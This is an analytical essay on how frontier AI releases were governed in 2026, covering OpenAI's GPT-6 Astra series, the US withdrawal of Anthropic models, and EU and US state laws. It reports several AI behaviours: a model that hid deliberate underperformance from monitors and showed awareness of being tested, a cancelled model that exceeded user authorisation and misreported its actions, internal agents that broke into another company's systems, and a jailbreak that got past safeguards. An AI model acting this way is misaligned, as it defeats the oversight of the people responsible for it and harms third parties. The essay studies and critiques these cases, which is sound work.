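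Adding a second safeguard helps less if it fails on the same requests as the first. Suppose a model refuses 91.5% of hostile requests, as in OpenAI's test, and a hypothetical classifier stops 90% of the rest. If the two fail independently, 0.85% of requests get through (0.085 × 0.10). If every request that gets past the model also gets past the classifier, 8.5% get through. Even at 0.85%, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have about a 57% chance of at least one success. Banning accounts therefore matters because it limits repeated attempts, and a refusal rate alone is a poor measure of residual risk. OpenAI publishes no overall estimate of how often requests get past its combined safeguards.

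OpenAI relies mainly on Astra's better behaviour in tests to guard against unauthorised actions, with monitoring as a second layer. A monitor reads the model's reasoning, checks its actions, and can stop a task that looks seriously wrong. Because it runs alongside the task, a harmful action can happen before the monitor stops the task.

The evidence on behaviour is encouraging but limited. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 8.83% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

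Monitoring had become harder too. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. The institute did not test whether the model evades monitors. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to do badly on purpose and hide the fact, and concluded that if the model tried this covertly "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Under a framework built on capability thresholds, a model that can hide its ability could be graded too low and would then face weaker requirements.

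OpenAI replies that Astra mostly evaded monitors when instructed to, and that it has seen no sign of complex reasoning hidden in innocent text. A monitor that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning also caught every attack on the decoy systems. But attacks are easier to notice than a model doing a task slightly worse than it could, and OpenAI's production monitor missed most of this underperformance even when it could see both actions and reasoning.

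The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on a longer, unpublished safeguards report, and OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it reported its own actions honestly.

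GPT-6 Astra had set a fairly high standard on both. In tests designed to tempt models into dishonesty about coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When its search tool was missing, it was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to leave this undisclosed.

None of the framework's capability thresholds required the cancellation, because they measure what a model can do and the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it behaved. But if it could hack as well as GPT-6 Astra, which seems likely, it was also Critical, and OpenAI would have needed a convincing argument that it would not cause harm on its own. The framework lists several claims that could support such an argument, including that a model has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception and that people can oversee what it does. A model that exceeds its authority more often and reports less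 honestly weakens both claims.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework doesn't specify how much deception is acceptable or require a model to behave at least as well as the one before it. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites the New York Times as reporting that the model did not meet safety standards. OpenAI may have a minimum standard for honesty outside the framework. The cancellation looks like a judgement that fitted the framework's purpose but didn't follow from any written threshold.

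Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. His case is stronger because there was no written limit. Different managers, or the same ones under more commercial pressure, could have released the model despite the same results without breaking any published rule. However, the relevant tests were OpenAI's own, so an outside body would have needed early access to the model or its results to make the decision.

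OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, includes a test called Blocker Deception and a separate section on the model's internal deployment. The cancellation made customers wait only a few weeks longer than planned for a new version. This did OpenAI only modest commercial harm, which suggests that a company that updates its models this often can drop a bad one without serious loss.

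### Whether a gate at release comes too late

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. No decision about public release could have prevented the break-in, because it happened during internal testing.

OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the incident. This is reassuring about its products but strengthens the objection to a gate at release. To find out the most a model can do, testers need a version that rarely refuses, and the framework calls for one. The assessment meant to make release safe therefore involves running the model in a more dangerous form than any customer will use.

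OpenAI had warned in the framework in 2025 that a model able to get past the company's containment and monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk. Yet the company had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that close monitoring of agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring" (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

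OpenAI responded by moving some of its checks to an earlier stage. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and isolated risky work more strictly from the internet. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting a problem. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent might therefore have about an hour before anyone stops it. That is short compared with the 12 hours Astra needed for the operating system, but long enough to copy data.

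OpenAI now also requires new Astra models to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before its staff can use them widely as coding agents. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended. This applies the idea of a safety case to training itself. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

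A check before training is difficult because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. Astra's test results changed OpenAI's assessment within days. Smaller training runs give some warning, and further checks during training can catch what those runs miss, but OpenAI still decides whether the evidence is good enough. An earlier check also doesn't replace the one at release. Criminals can't misuse a model they can't access, so the decision to give millions of people access still matters a great deal.

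Strict rules at release could also encourage companies to keep their strongest models for themselves. This would keep the models away from most criminals, but the company's own agents would keep using them close to its code, its training systems and the weights of other models. Defenders outside the company would lose access to the models, and the public would learn less about them. The framework covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, but the company promises to publish its findings for "major deployments". GPT-6 Astra came with a long system card and results from several outside testers, while most of what the public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra comes from press reports. The decision not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra did not settle whether OpenAI's own staff could keep using it.

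## When governments decide: the June 2026 withdrawals and the laws on release

In the cases so far, the company that built a model also decided whether to release it. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues doubted that this would be enough and described three ways to enforce safety standards, which a government could combine.

The mildest option is self-regulation. Companies agree on standards, and outside bodies certify those that meet them. A company can still ignore the standards, but the scheme trains the auditors and develops the tests that a regulator would need later. A supervisory authority goes further, because it has legal power over companies that break the rules. It can demand information, inspect sites, name offenders publicly, fine them and shut the worst out of the market, although most of these measures come after the damage has been done.

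To get a deployment licence, a company would have to show before release that its model met specified safety standards, much as a drug company has to test a medicine before selling it. A development licence would apply before training, and could require an early risk assessment and protection against theft. The argument for licensing development is that a model can be stolen before its release, and that staff and testers are already using it by then. Precedents include the special certificate that experimental aircraft in the United States need before anyone may test them.

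Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They wanted to reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. They also worried that premature rules would reflect a poor understanding of the technology and be hard to change, or would delay safety research. Regulators who know less than the companies they oversee may end up serving those companies (regulatory capture). A government could also abuse the power to block a model for "narrow political interests". Anderljung and colleagues asked what checks would prevent that, but didn't settle on an answer.

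### June 2026, by date

The US government began with the mildest option, a voluntary framework. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave federal agencies 60 days to design it. Developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to help decide which models the framework covered.

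The order explicitly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In the terms of the 2023 proposal, it provides for an assessment but doesn't tie the result to a form of release, and it has no rule for a model that does alarmingly well in the tests.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive work. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to a Reuters story on teiss, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

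Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government published no risk assessment. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter and found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. Lutnick did cite a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but he gave no evidence of what the models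 could do for them.

The two sides described the background very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which he likened to making a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

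Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence from the government. It said that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

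On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for the missing assessment. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the worrying ability was unique to one model, whether officials had tested every model against the same standard, what would persuade officials to restore access, and who would decide. A deployment decision protocol would have settled most of these questions beforehand.

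Lutnick partly relented on 26 June and let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the government had requested the limited preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a staff memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

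OpenAI's framework didn't require such a small release, since the company had found the model to be below its Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI did give uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for releasing it in phases. But it objected that this kind of government process keeps the best tools from people defending computer systems, and said the process should not become "the long-term default".

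The Commerce Department withdrew its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and the models returned the next day. OpenAI got approval for a broad launch about a week later.

### Was the intervention justified?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence, though it comes from the company with the most to gain. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's weaker models.

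This is a good argument from marginal risk, but it leaves out that a jailbreak is also evidence about the safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using hacking skills that Anthropic calls better than any other model's. A method that extracts an easy answer today might, with some work, extract a harder one.

Anthropic replied that it had set its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the method got past them only for requests within this margin. It then trained a new filter that stops the method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more ordinary programming requests. An outsider would need Amazon's report and the government's tests to judge who was right.

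Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later defended the decision before a House committee. He said that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation handles such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new filters and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that its Commerce Secretary had treated as inadequate. But this is Anthropic's account, and the company doesn't say when the researchers formed that view.

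Export controls were also poorly suited to the danger because they restrict access by nationality. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could have kept access while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic lost it. The second letter exempted the company's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the legal reasoning novel. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the export-control bureau had concluded that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't cover it. Rozenshtein nevertheless considers the authority plausible on its face. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

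### A licence in practice

Adam Conner, of the Center for American Progress, argues that these events added up to a "de facto" licensing system. He makes the case in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, and at greater length in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a licence, but the government now sets the standard for a model, helps to choose who gets it early, and in effect determines when the public can have it. Companies will treat the government's requests as orders because they have seen a competitor lose its two best models.

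The administration can point to the disclaimer in its order and to OpenAI's agreement to the limited preview. Kessler made that defence harder when a congressman asked him how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", which is close to the threat Conner describes.

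Anderljung and colleagues thought a licence needed specified standards that a company can show it has met. If this is a licence, it lacks them. Agencies finished the framework around the end of July, but the White House has not published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July.

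Some secrecy is defensible, because publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers. There seems to be less reason to hide what happens to a model that fails, or how a company becomes a trusted partner. Conner describes hypothetical cases in which a president gives one political party early access before an election and refuses it to the other, or holds back a model while a company his family has invested in releases its own. The suspicion of favouritism still has some basis, since the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label the company a "supply chain risk".

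Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute.

### Three laws and one question

Europe, California and New York have all passed laws on frontier models. The laws differ in whether they forbid release above some level of risk or only require a developer to publish its own rule and follow it.

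The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are roughly those that could harm society on a large scale. The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives them a recognised way to comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must define risk acceptance criteria in advance, using measurable tiers and a safety margin, and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable by those criteria. It then sends the EU's AI Office a report that must give its reasons for proceeding and the conditions under which they would no longer hold.

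So the Code does forbid release above a certain level of risk, but the company chooses the level, and the European Commission can challenge its choice. From August 2026 the Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict or withdraw a model. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

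California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no such prohibition. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

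New York came closer to a ban. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law drops the ban and follows California's approach of requiring disclosure and compliance with the developer's own framework. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

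| Law | Forbids release above some level of risk? | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that sign | The company, subject to challenge by the Commission |
| SB 53 | No | The company, if its own framework sets one |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Yes | The courts, case by case |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No | The company, if its own framework sets one |

The difference matters for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI graded Critical but released because it considered the safeguards sufficient. Under the original RAISE Act, New York's attorney general could have asked a court whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. Under SB 53, California can ask only whether OpenAI followed its own framework. That question still matters, because it is debatable whether OpenAI obeyed its rule about halting development. If the company relies on the same framework for SB 53,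 the state can now enforce that formerly voluntary rule.

But the penalty under SB 53 is small, at most $1 million per violation. A 3% fine under the European law would be $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

The New York ban would also have been hard to apply, because "unreasonable" is no more precise than the "sufficiently high confidence" of the 2023 proposal. Courts often apply such words to cars and medicines, but in those cases they can draw on long records of accidents.

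### Who gains from a gate

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, replied to the 2023 paper within days in an essay called *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argues that the law should regulate harmful uses rather than the release of models, because nobody can guarantee what people will do with a general-purpose model, just as nobody can with a computer or a pen. If only a few companies and governments may hold the full model, everyone else is limited to whatever restricted version they offer. Howard thinks this imbalance of power is a grave danger, and that a society defends itself better when many people can study and use the technology.

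Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had argued against licensing a month before the paper appeared, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They expected the cost of building a model of any given ability to keep falling, so that a licence would soon have to bind a vast number of developers around the world. They also argued that licensing would leave the market to a few companies, so thousands of products would depend on the same few models and share their flaws. They preferred to strengthen defences where attacks happen.

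Anderljung and colleagues share some of these concerns. They concede that licensing could centralise power, and propose subsidies for smaller developers, public support for wide access to low-risk, high-benefit models, and action against abuses of market dominance. They also say that their plan partly relies on frontier models staying expensive. If millions of people could build one, Anderljung and colleagues would put more effort into regulating how models are used and defending against misuse, which is largely what Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. So the two sides disagree partly about how long dangerous abilities will stay in the hands of a few developers.

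The events of June 2026 support Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, but only for the easy flaws in Amazon's report. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, and an American licensing requirement would not have stopped it. Anthropic says no other model equalled Mythos 5 at hacking. Even a lead of a few months gives defenders time to repair their systems.

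Howard's fear of concentrated power looks better founded after June. Officials approved the first customers for GPT-5.6, and American allies lost a tool they had been using for defence. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies have read the unpublished rules, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The James Madison Institute adds that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which may start with safety and extend to what a model is allowed to say.

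However, keeping the government out would not have produced the open access Howard wants. Anthropic had already limited Claude Mythos Preview to partners it chose in April, before any official told it to. When a model is dangerous enough, some small group will probably decide who gets it, and a company answers to even fewer people than a government does. The government also intervened without a licensing law, using a law written for other purposes that gave Anthropic no published standard to meet and no set route of appeal. A statute could provide both, though Howard would still object that it made government control over access permanent.
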